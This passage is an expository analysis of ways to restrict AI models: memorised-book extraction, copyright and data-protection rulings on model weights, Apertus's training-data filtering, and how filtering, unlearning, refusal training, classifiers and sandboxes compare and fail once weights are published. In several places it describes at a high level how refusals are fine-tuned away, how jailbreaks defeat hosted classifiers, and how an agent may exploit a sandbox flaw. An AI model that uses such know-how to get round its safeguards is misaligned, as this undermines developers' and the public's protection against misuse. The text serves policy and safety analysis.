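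A low extraction rate does not prove that a book is absent from the weights, because the rate can depend on the length of the prompt. The researchers could extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 with a prompt of 50 tokens from the novel, and nearly 80 per cent with 800 tokens.

Extracting a book this way requires a copy of it, so the researchers also tried to recover *Harry Potter* without one. They gave Llama 3.1 only the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it write 50 tokens at a time, using its own earlier output as the next prompt. Their program had to supply the chapter headings because the model tended to stop at the end of each chapter. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers call this an extreme case and note that there are easier ways to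 pirate a novel.

### One novel under each restriction

A company that wants an assistant to discuss *Harry Potter* but not recite it could leave the book out of the training data. The model would still learn the plot from reviews and encyclopedias, and copyright protects an author's wording rather than the bare facts of a story. But deleting one file or blocking one website does not remove all the copies of the book from the training data.

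In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed every website that had opted out of AI training, including that of the *New York Times*, from a large collection of web text. The share of documents sharing a long passage with the newspaper's articles fell only from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent, mainly because other sites had republished the articles. To keep *Harry Potter* out, the company would have to search all its training data for sentences from the books.

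The company could instead train on the book and then stop the model from reciting it. An output filter can compare each answer with a list of protected texts, and refusal training can teach the model to decline requests for whole chapters. The model keeps everything it learned from the book, but the company has still copied the book for training and may need permission for that.

A third possibility is for the company to license the book and keep it in a database. The assistant could then look up a passage and quote a few lines. The publisher would receive a fee and could withdraw the book at any time. This arrangement gives the publisher little control if the model has memorised the text, so the company would also have to leave the book out of training.

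The table shows what happens to each arrangement when the company publishes the weights.

| Restriction | On the company's own service | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Book left out of training | The model can recite only passages it learned from other sources | Still works, unless someone fine-tunes the model on the book |
| Recitation blocked | The filter and the trained refusals stop most attempts | Users can omit the filter and train away the refusals, and the text is still in the weights |
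| Book retrieved under licence | The company controls access and can record each quotation | The database stays with the company, but users can give the model their own copy |

As with virology, only the restriction on training data still works once the weights are released. Users may not even have to remove refusals, because some developers also publish the base model, which hasn't been trained to refuse. Cooper and colleagues studied published base models.

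### Two courts on what the weights contain

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled on whether a model can itself be a copy of the works it was trained on.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court found the lyrics "reproducibly contained" in the models behind ChatGPT and treated this memorisation as reproduction under copyright law. On 11 November the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It held OpenAI responsible rather than the users who had asked for the lyrics, because OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and run them.

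A week earlier, the English High Court had ruled on a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which develops the image model Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports in Press Gazette that Getty dropped its main complaint about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into the country. The court accepted that something intangible, such as a file, can be an infringing copy, but only if it contains a copy of the work. Getty lost on this point because Stable Diffusion's weights did not contain one.

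The German and English rulings are probably closer than The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* suggests by describing them as opposites, because the evidence in the two cases was so different. GEMA could show that the model output lyrics. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, the English court accepted that models can memorise works, but Getty neither alleged nor proved that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of its pictures. If someone brought Cooper and colleagues' results on *Harry Potter* before an English court, the court might apply the same reasoning and decide that Llama 3.1 does contain a copy.

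The Munich view is the more dangerous one for a developer who publishes weights. If memorised lyrics are a copy, everyone in Germany who downloads the model probably makes another. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that a provider might comply by filtering answers, buying licences or retraining future versions, but filtering is little use to the publisher of an open model. It is also unclear who would be responsible. OpenAI chose the data, trained the models and ran them, whereas the developer of an open model chooses the data and trains the model, but someone else runs it.

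The English view is more favourable to developers because it lets them train a model abroad and offer it for download in the United Kingdom, as long as the weights do not store protected works. Testing for memorisation before release would still be wise.

Neither ruling is final. OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. GEMA has won another case in the Munich Regional Court, against the music generator Suno. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de, says that Suno may no longer copy certain works or train on them without permission, but that judgment is not final either. Google may have to answer for copyright infringement in what its Gemini assistant writes, in the view of an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The adviser's opinion concerns a hosted system's output,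 so it may not settle the status of the weights.

Getty took its case to the English Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy even if it does not contain a copy of any work. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that if Getty wins, the decision would presumably cover the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion but not the web version, whose weights stay on servers abroad. Stability AI could then avoid liability by offering the model only as a service. The law would in effect favour hosted models over downloadable ones, even if the weights were identical.

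Cooper and colleagues expect a similar problem in the United States. Two American courts have held that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, a legal exception for certain unlicensed copying. That defence may be harder to apply to a model that its developer distributes than to copies the developer uses internally. Damages can reach $150,000 per book, and a court could order the model destroyed. The researchers see no good reason to treat open models more harshly, but they do not want to excuse developers who carelessly make memorisation more likely. One of them, the law professor Mark Lemley, has represented AI companies in copyright cases.

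### When a model contains personal data

Data protection law raises a similar question about the weights, but the exact wording of a model's output matters less. A model trained on a newspaper report of a man's bankruptcy can reveal the bankruptcy in a new sentence. This would probably not infringe the newspaper's copyright, but the information is still personal data. Preventing word-for-word recitation therefore protects authors better than it protects the people they write about.

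In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the data protection authorities of the EU's member states, published Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. It rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, and asks the authorities to decide case by case. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions:

- There is only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model.
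- There is only an insignificant likelihood that someone would obtain such data by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or by accident.

The authorities must consider every method the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. If the model passes, EU data protection law does not apply to the model, but it does apply to personal data people later enter into it.

This test is harder for an open model to pass. The provider of a hosted model can point to its filters and to limits on how many questions a user may ask. Someone with the weights can remove the filters, ask millions of questions and calculate the exact probability of each answer, as Cooper and colleagues did with books. The opinion distinguishes between a model available to the public and one that only a company's employees can use. A developer who wants to publish an anonymous model therefore has to make the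 weights themselves safe, mainly through the choice of training data and training method.

If the model is not anonymous, the man with the bankruptcy may be entitled to have his data deleted. The provider of a hosted model can block answers about him within hours, remove the article from its training data and eventually replace the model. The developer of an open model can do the same for its next version, but not for the copies people have already downloaded. Even if it publishes a corrected version, the man would have to find the other operators and ask each one separately.

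### Apertus, an open model with restricted data

Apertus is an open-weight model whose developers started by restricting its training data. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They also published the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain in their technical report, *Apertus*, that anyone can undo an open model's safety training. They therefore applied their restrictions before training and left protection against jailbreaks to whoever deploys the model.

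Website owners can list the automated programs they want to keep out in a file called robots.txt. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect the pages, so an owner who objects later is too late. The Apertus team applied later objections to old data as well:

1. It ranked websites by how much text they contributed, and selected the top million in English and the top million in other languages.
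2. It looked up each site's robots.txt file as of January 2025. If it could not find one, it treated the site's text as usable.
3. If the file blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted everything from that site, going back to 2013.

This removed about 8 per cent of the English text and 4 per cent of the rest, but it did not remove copies on other websites. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) says the team used the same January 2025 list again for Apertus 1.5, which came out in July 2026. If a site's owner first objected in the spring of 2025, the new version may therefore still have trained on the site's older pages.

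To protect privacy, the team replaced e-mail addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders. A program can find these easily because they have a fixed format, but it would not recognise a sentence about someone's bankruptcy as private information.

To reduce memorisation, the team used a method called Goldfish loss. Like the loss masking that Rathi and Radford used to filter out medicine, it ignores how well the model predicted certain tokens, but it picks about one token in 50 whatever the subject:

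loss = −(1/N) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | preceding tokens)

P is the probability the model gave to the correct token xᵢ. Gᵢ is 0 for ignored tokens and 1 for the others, and N is the number of tokens that are not ignored. The 50 tokens before each token determine whether the algorithm ignores it, so the same tokens are ignored every time an identical passage appears. When the model later generates the passage, it has to predict those tokens without having been trained on them there, and a wrong prediction can lead it away from the original.

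The team tested this by inserting passages from out-of-copyright books into the training data, some once and others up to 128 times. It then gave the model the beginning of each passage and compared its continuation with the original. On average, the overlap was no greater than for passages the model had never seen. This is good evidence that the method works for exact repetitions.

The method works less well for famous texts. Of 10,672 test passages, the model reproduced 22 largely word for word, all from works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. Many websites carry these texts with slightly different line breaks or spacing. A small difference changes which words the algorithm ignores, so the model can learn from one version a word that the algorithm ignored in another. Popular modern novels also circulate in many versions, so the method may be weakest for books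 like *Harry Potter*, where memorisation is the greatest problem.

### What the restrictions cost Apertus

The table compares the larger Apertus model with three others, using test results from the Apertus team's 2025 report. Like Apertus, OLMo 2 has public training data. Llama and Qwen are open-weight models whose developers have not published their training data.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Cultural knowledge, average of five tests |
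|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion weights | 69.6 | 77.6 | 61.5 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion weights | 77.9 | 88.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 87.5 | 94.8 | 69.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion weights | 86.6 | 88.6 | 66.8 |

Apertus was clearly behind in 2025, but the table does not show how much of the gap came from respecting opt-outs. About 40 per cent of its training text was not in English, and most of the other models had extra training by reward, which particularly improves performance in mathematics.

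Fan and colleagues isolated the effect of the opt-outs by training pairs of small models that differed only in their data. On ten tests of general ability, the model trained without the opted-out websites scored about the same on average as the unrestricted one (42.8 versus 42.5). Removing another 1,158 news publishers also made almost no difference, probably because other websites repeat the same facts. The restricted model was worse at questions about tables and lists, and at resisting deliberately misleading claims. The researchers also found a noticeable loss in medicine, where a few large publishers hold much of the best material. These models had only 1.5 billion weights, and a larger model might lose more because it can absorb more specialist detail.

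Respecting opt-outs therefore seems to reduce a general assistant's performance only a little, and a medical one's more. A hospital could recover some of the lost performance by licensing the missing journals and letting the model search them.

Apertus has had more difficulty with deletion requests. In a discussion of *Apertus* on the Open Source Initiative's forum, a participant quotes the model's original usage policy, which promised users a regularly updated file of hashes, which are codes calculated from pieces of text. Users could have filtered the names of people who had asked for deletion without receiving a readable list of them. The policy also made each user independently responsible for complying with data protection law. But the participant points out that someone who receives the model from another user under its open-source licence need not accept the policy.

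According to the model card for Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, no output filter is currently available. The developers instead try to handle deletion requests by changing their data filters and publishing new weights at least twice a year, and they strongly advise users to update every six months. However, they made version 1.5 by continuing to train version 1.0, so removing an article from the new data does not necessarily remove what the model had already learned from it. To be sure of removing it, they would have to retrain from scratch, which is too expensive to do for every request.

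Users also have to install the update. Liip's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports more than four million downloads in the first year, while the project's community manager knew of at least 70 outside deployments. The developers could contact the operators of those deployments, but they cannot find everyone else who still runs an old copy.

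## Comparing how effective the restrictions are

The company behind the virology assistant cannot afford every restriction, so it wants to know whether filtering its training data would reduce the risk more than a better classifier would. Nobody has measured this directly. Researchers have measured the effect of each restriction in units suited to that restriction, and there is no reliable way to convert between them.

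### What each measure leaves out

Researchers usually measure the strength of a safeguard stored in a model's weights by counting the fine-tuning steps or tokens an attacker needs to undo it. The count also depends on the attacker's settings and data. Casper and colleagues point out that a model can resist one kind of tampering and fail against another, and that researchers differ in whether they measure tokens, steps, computing power or effort.

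The number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands is not a fixed property of the safeguard, because it can change even when the model's answers stay the same. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same answers, and some of them respond faster to training. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* in such equivalent forms. In short fine-tuning runs, the rewritten filtered model learned its training questions about as well as the original unfiltered one, and a rewritten unfiltered model learned more slowly than the original filtered one. These runs had fewer than 300 steps, so it is unclear whether the advantage of filtering that O'Brien and colleagues measured over 10,000 steps would disappear too.

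Summaries of this research often leave out what their figures measure. Bengio and colleagues write that filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than safeguards added after training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a similar figure. Both cite *Deep Ignorance*, where the number compares amounts of fine-tuning, not harm. Maiwald and colleagues write of "orders of magnitude", yet Rathi and Radford found that undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning. Even a large ratio may make little practical difference. For someone with $1,000 to spend, a safeguard that costs $50 to undo is hardly more of an obstacle than one that costs $5.

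Rathi and Radford's effective compute slowdown measures how much a filter worsens a model's text prediction, but not how hard the filter's effect is to undo or whether better prediction would help someone do laboratory work.

For hosted systems, testers record how many hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak. The number depends on the expert and on which techniques are already public, and it can change as soon as the company updates its classifiers.

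Tse and colleagues recommend that developers also estimate the safety gap, which is the difference in a model's dangerous ability with and without its safeguards. They cite evidence that the gap widens as models get larger. The gap does not measure how hard the safeguards are to remove.

The published prices are not directly comparable because they cover different things. The researchers who spent less than $200 to remove an open model's refusals did not have to teach it anything. O'Brien and colleagues' estimate of tens of thousands of dollars is for collecting dangerous documents, and FAR.AI's figure of about $14,000 is for reliably defeating a well-protected hosted model. None of these prices includes the risk of arrest or the years it takes to learn laboratory work.

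Each result also covers only some harms. A biology filter does nothing to prevent fraud, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says researchers do not yet understand which abilities filtering works for. The lost benefits are just as hard to add up, because they differ in kind and affect different people. A classifier blocks a share of legitimate requests, a filter lowers some test scores, and a spending limit leaves some work unfinished.

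A company may also care whether it can change a restriction later and whether outsiders can check it. Anyone can test published weights repeatedly, knowing the model has not changed, but they usually have to trust the developer's account of what was filtered out of the training data. Outsiders can try to get past a hosted classifier, but the company may replace it the next day. They can rarely see the permissions a business sets on its own network.

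Which of two safeguards is harder to defeat can depend on the attacker. Suppose an expert needs seven hours to jailbreak one model, and undoing the data filtering of another takes 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. A programmer with the right documents might find the fine-tuning easier. A biologist who cannot program might be unable to fine-tune at all, but might make some progress on the jailbreak by rewording questions. No single conversion between hours and steps could therefore be right for both people.

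### Eight restrictions side by side

The table therefore compares the restrictions by how they work instead of giving each a score.

| Restriction | What it removes | Who can undo it | Does it survive publication of the weights? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the weights | Outsiders' freedom to run and modify the model | The developer or a thief, and partly a competitor through distillation | No | Less outside research, privacy and independence for users |
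| Filtering training data | Knowledge of a subject | Anyone with the weights and suitable text, and partly anyone who supplies a document | Largely for language models, poorly for protein models | Lost knowledge of related subjects, and expensive mistakes |
| Unlearning | Use of knowledge that is still in the weights | Anyone who can fine-tune the model | Only until someone fine-tunes it | Some damage to other abilities |
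| Removable modules | Knowledge of a subject, for chosen users | The operator, or anyone who obtains the module | Yes, if the developer keeps the module back, though researchers have tested only fairly small models | Labelled data and a special training method |
| Retrieval limits | Access to particular documents | Whoever runs the system, or a user with another copy | No, but a private database stays with its owner | Missed sources and the work of managing access |
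| Refusal training | Willingness to answer | Anyone with the weights, or a user with a jailbreak | Only until someone removes it | Refused legitimate requests |
| Safeguard classifiers | Requests and answers that look dangerous | Whoever runs the system, or a user with a jailbreak | No, because users can leave them out | Blocked legitimate requests and extra computing |
| Permissions and sandboxes | Actions that an agent could take | Whoever runs the system, or an agent that finds a flaw | Only if the new operator sets them up | Slower work and staff time for approvals |

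A restriction tends to keep working after the weights are released if undoing it requires something the developer has not published. Undoing it takes a collection of suitable documents for a filtered language model, and the missing module for a modular one. Filtering protects protein models less well because anyone can download most of the missing sequences. Removing refusals requires little more than the weights, which the developer has already released.

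But a restriction that still works after the weights are published may not be the best one for a hosted model. A classifier combined with an account check can allow a question from a vaccine laboratory and block the same question from a stranger, which data filtering cannot do. A company that never intends to publish its weights would gain less from the durability of filtering, though it would still help if the weights were stolen.

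### The arithmetic of layers

Most companies combine several restrictions. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes represent weaknesses. To cause harm, a threat has to pass through a hole in every slice. The four slices are training, safeguards in the deployed product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to withstand harm.

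Suppose that the virology assistant has filtered training data, trained refusals and a classifier, and that each fails to stop one dangerous request in ten. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real rates. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

With data filtering, refusals and a classifier all in place, about 10 of 10,000 dangerous requests would succeed. If the company then publishes the weights, users can remove the refusals and run the model without the classifier. Only the filtering remains, and it fails one time in ten, so about 1,000 of the requests would succeed. The number may be even higher, because an attacker can now fine-tune the model to restore the missing knowledge.

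The calculation changes if the safeguards share a weakness. For example, a dangerous request that looks exactly like ordinary vaccine research might get past all three. Let *c* be the share of dangerous requests that defeat every safeguard at once, and let *q* be the rate at which each safeguard independently fails on the rest. Then:

chance that all three fail = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*³

In the table, each safeguard's overall failure rate stays at one in ten, and only the proportion of failures they have in common changes. These numbers are also invented.

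| Requests that defeat all three safeguards at once | All three fail, hosted model | Remaining safeguard fails, published model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If a shared weakness affects just 1 per cent of requests, the hosted system fails about eleven times as often as multiplying the separate failure rates would suggest. Publishing the weights makes failure 100 times as likely when the failures are independent, but only twice as likely when a shared weakness affects 5 per cent of requests, because the hosted system's extra safeguards were preventing fewer failures than they seemed to.

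In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine whether seven methods of making AI systems safe might fail under seven conditions. One condition, developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety, could weaken many safeguards at once. They tentatively conclude, from reasoning rather than experiment, that the methods share many weaknesses. In their view, a method that fails under different conditions from the others can deserve more research than a more reliable method that fails when the others do.

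Programming experiments show roughly how strong such correlations can be. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. The paper also cites research which found that more capable models make more strongly correlated errors.

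These results are a reason for the company to be careful, although they do not give a value for *c*, because writing a program is a different task from recognising a dangerous request. If the company uses the same language model to write training examples for the refusals and for the classifier, both may miss the same unusual requests. A probe that examines the model's activations, or payment software that blocks a transfer whatever the model writes, is more likely to fail in different cases from the refusals.

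The multiplication also doesn't account for repeated attempts. With a failure rate of one in a thousand, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. A hosting company can notice the attempts and close the account, but someone who has downloaded the model can keep trying unnoticed.

### Stages and attackers

Researchers have proposed several frameworks for comparing safeguards. Casper and colleagues sort those for open-weight models into five stages:

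1. choosing the training data;
2. training the model to resist tampering;
3. testing what happens when someone does tamper with it;
4. releasing it in stages;
5. tracing modified copies afterwards.

The list leaves out content filters and other safeguards that are just as useful for hosted models and that users of an open model can easily disable. A developer can use it to find a stage they have neglected, but not to tell which stage matters most.

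Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report covers hosted models as well. It groups safeguards into those that make the model safer, those that monitor and control it in use, and those that help people trace models and AI-generated content, and it gives a main limitation of each safeguard. Human oversight, for example, can fail because people tend to trust automated systems too much. The report is a better guide for a company that has not yet decided whether to release its model's weights, though it also gives no common measure of effectiveness.

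Another approach is to ask whom a safeguard would stop. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker:

- Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's.

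Trained refusals may stop most ordinary users of the virology assistant. Filtered data could also stop a skilled developer who has no collection of virology papers, but probably not a well-resourced laboratory with its own measurements. If the model's weights are open, a professional team needs to strip the safeguards only once, and ordinary users can then download the result. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it. On a hosted service, a shared jailbreak has a similar effect, but only until the company blocks it.

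Zhang proposes describing attackers in more detail, because a test result depends on which attacker the testers had in mind. Allowing a model 100 attempts at a task represents an attacker with more time and money than allowing it five. In April 2026 Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers. Magic, an American company, describes a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing power, while Amazon mentions only a non-expert in its biological threshold. Cohere, Naver, Nvidia and xAI describe no attacker for either biological or computer-security risks. Two companies could therefore both report that a model gives attackers little help but have very different attackers in mind.

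Zhang also found that DeepSeek, MiniMax and other major open-weight developers had mostly not published such descriptions. These developers have the most reason to publish them, because their decisions are the hardest to correct. Z.AI has since set out its assumptions in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI.

### Estimating the harm prevented

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* converts the time that testers need to defeat a hosted assistant's safeguards into an estimate of harm. Its attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The estimate has three steps:

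1. Experts estimate how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of work, and how long different novices would persist. This gives the risk that exists without the assistant.
2. They repeat the estimate for an assistant without safeguards, and then subtract the time that novices would lose to the safeguards.
3. They compare the two results. The difference is the risk that the protected assistant adds.

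To measure the lost time, the developer pays testers to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. Closing their accounts would interrupt the tests, so the developer adds a time penalty instead. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks and open a new account.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 novices attempt an attack in a year. Eighty give up after one month and twenty continue for six. The safeguards delay each novice by two months.

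| Situation | Chance of success after one month | Chance of success after six months | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.2 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 3% | 0.6 |

The assistant adds 1.6 expected attacks without safeguards and 0.4 with them, so the safeguards prevent three quarters of the added risk, mostly by discouraging the people who give up early. If the company publishes the weights and someone shares a copy with the safeguards removed, the two months shrink to the time it takes to download that copy, and the expected number of attacks returns to about 1.8.

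This approach comes closest to putting different safeguards on one scale, because it expresses all of them as harm prevented. But the conversion depends on experts' guesses about how many people would attack, how persistent they would be and how much the assistant would help them. A developer could make a weak safeguard look good by assuming attackers give up quickly. The example also covers only a hosted assistant. It relies on the developer noticing a rising risk and correcting the system within a set period, such as a month, and a developer can't correct weights that people have already downloaded.

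In Tse and colleagues' framework, a release is unacceptable when the risk it creates exceeds what society can withstand. A model might therefore become acceptable to release once companies that manufacture DNA screen their orders. This makes sense for a service that operates in one country, but open weights are available everywhere at once, so a developer would also have to consider the least prepared countries.

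### Preparing for wide availability

No restriction in the comparison table is permanent. Attackers can gradually weaken a model's safeguards, and other developers usually release similar models within months. Some writers conclude that restrictions can only delay the spread of dangerous abilities, and that society should prepare for it.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner recommends making the most of what she calls adaptation buffers. The notes to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Helen Toner* define an adaptation buffer as the time between the first demonstration of an ability and its wide availability. Toner considers using this time "more realistic and less authoritarian" than trying to keep the ability from spreading.

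The comparison with nuclear weapons supports doubts about AI nonproliferation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Inspectors could at least focus on scarce materials such as enriched uranium. Training a leading AI model also requires something scarce, a very large number of advanced chips, but copying a finished model does not.

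Bengio and colleagues divide society's preparations into four kinds of measure, which make an attack harder to carry out, limit the damage while it is happening, help a country recover, and reduce the danger from later attacks. For a biological attack, these are, in order, screening DNA orders, early detection and quarantine, stockpiled vaccines and equipment, and stronger international rules. For a cyberattack, they include stronger login checks, isolating infected machines, restoring data from offline copies, and reporting incidents so that others can learn from them. All of these work regardless of which model the attacker used, and many also help against natural outbreaks and ordinary crime.

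*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes preparation as a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked. Measurement is the weakest step so far. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well most of these responses work against harm from AI. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators for comparing how well societies could cope, but choosing the indicators requires assumptions about how an AI-related shock would unfold.

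A well-prepared institution may still fail if the others it depends on are unprepared. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. A stockpile of vaccines could likewise be of little use if hospitals lacked the staff to give them. Private companies also have little incentive to pay for protection that mostly benefits other people. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint fund for societal resilience, for example, is worth $2 million. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but to a range of causes that includes resilience to AI.

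Preparation takes time, and restrictions on the models provide some of it, so preparation does not replace them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want both. Their *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for more investment in tamper-resistant safeguards, stronger defences in the most exposed sectors, and common standards for deciding when a model is safe to publish. They also propose that specialists in fields such as biosecurity exchange information with AI safety institutes, so that the specialists hear about new AI abilities early. Their longer report, *Beyond the Binary* (2025), warns against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety.

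Keeping a model unavailable for even six months can prevent attacks, even if anyone can download it afterwards. The delay also gives defenders time to prepare, but how much this helps depends on how long the defence takes. Vaccines take much longer than software updates, so work on biological defences has to start well before a dangerous model exists. In both cases, defenders can use the time only if someone tells them what the newest models can do while those models are still restricted.

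## Company policies and laws that combine the restrictions

The company behind the virology assistant may have to meet conditions in its own safety policy before it releases a model. Governments also impose duties that depend on the model's size, its training data and whether anyone can download it. DeepSeek's new policy is stricter for developers who publish their model's weights, but several laws are more lenient for them, even though publishing the weights disables most behavioural restrictions.

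### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek put a 12-page summary of its risk policy on its website. By the next day the document was gone, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), though other people had saved copies. It is unclear why DeepSeek removed the summary or whether the company will change it.

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has nearly the same four categories. DeepSeek says it will keep publishing weights, but it assesses publication separately from its hosted service, so a model approved for hosting does not automatically qualify for download.

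*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that, for each category, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The last answer can differ between the hosted service and the published weights. The company then compares the model with existing ones and places it in a tier.

| Tier | The model's ability in a category | Conditions for publishing the weights |
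|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below leading hosted models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of staged release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading hosted models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

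DeepSeek takes its red lines, the risks it will not accept, from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework defines each red line by where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible.

A model gets a separate tier in each category. If the virology assistant were mediocre at programming but better at virology than any hosted model, it would be in L1 for cyberattacks and L3 for biology. The company could then publish it only if it met the L3 conditions. An average score across many tests would not show how capable the model is at virology.

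For L2 models, DeepSeek also prefers safeguards that still work after release. The experiments on language models suggest that filtering the training data should meet this preference better than trained refusals. DeepSeek's list of safeguards includes checking the sources of its pretraining data and strictly filtering the text.

### Where the policy may fall short

For every model it intends to publish, DeepSeek runs tests without the filters on its servers. ChinaTechNews calls these tests a centrepiece of the policy. They are clearly better than testing only the hosted product, but they may still underestimate what an attacker could do, because the model keeps its trained refusals, which fine-tuning can remove. DeepSeek also asks what a model tends to do, but fine-tuning can change that too. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss was a more demanding test because researchers deliberately trained the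 refusals away.

A model's tier also depends on which models other companies have released. If a competitor publishes a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, every weaker DeepSeek model falls into L1 for biology and needs no red-line analysis, even if it is dangerous too. Each of these models might add little marginal risk, but many such additions can accumulate. DeepSeek plans to record each model's marginal and cumulative contributions to a risk, but recording them does not limit them.

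The L3 boundary also moves, because hosted models keep improving. A model that matches the best hosted models in December may be behind them by summer, and DeepSeek could then publish the same weights under the L2 conditions. The policy may therefore delay the release of DeepSeek's most capable models more often than it prevents their release, though the red-line analysis could still rule out a release altogether.

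The protection the L3 conditions give depends mostly on the safety margin, which has no fixed numerical size. DeepSeek must document the margin internally but has not promised to publish the full analysis. Vague limits are common in such policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it examined below 25 per cent for how well the company defined the risks it would tolerate.

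DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from management and from teams such as safety, law and product. It can invite outside experts, but everyone with a permanent seat works for the company. DeepSeek also separates the teams that test models from those that release them. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether AI companies will keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

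If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Fine-tuning quickly reverses unlearning, so lasting removal would require filtering the data and repeating much of the training. The company would therefore do better to assess the danger before pretraining. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their most advanced models because they intend to publish the weights.

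### Tiered release as a general rule

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose that all developers of advanced models release them in tiers. Regardless of its commercial interests or views on open source, a developer would have to assess the risks and demonstrate safety before making a model more open. Özcan and colleagues also criticise governments for promoting open models while leaving most of the risks unaddressed.

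The virology company could apply this idea in four steps:

1. It offers the hosted assistant only to the vetted laboratory and a few outside testers.
2. It opens the service to the public, with classifiers and account checks, and watches for misuse.
3. It gives the weights to a small group of specialists under contract, who try to remove the refusals and restore the filtered knowledge.
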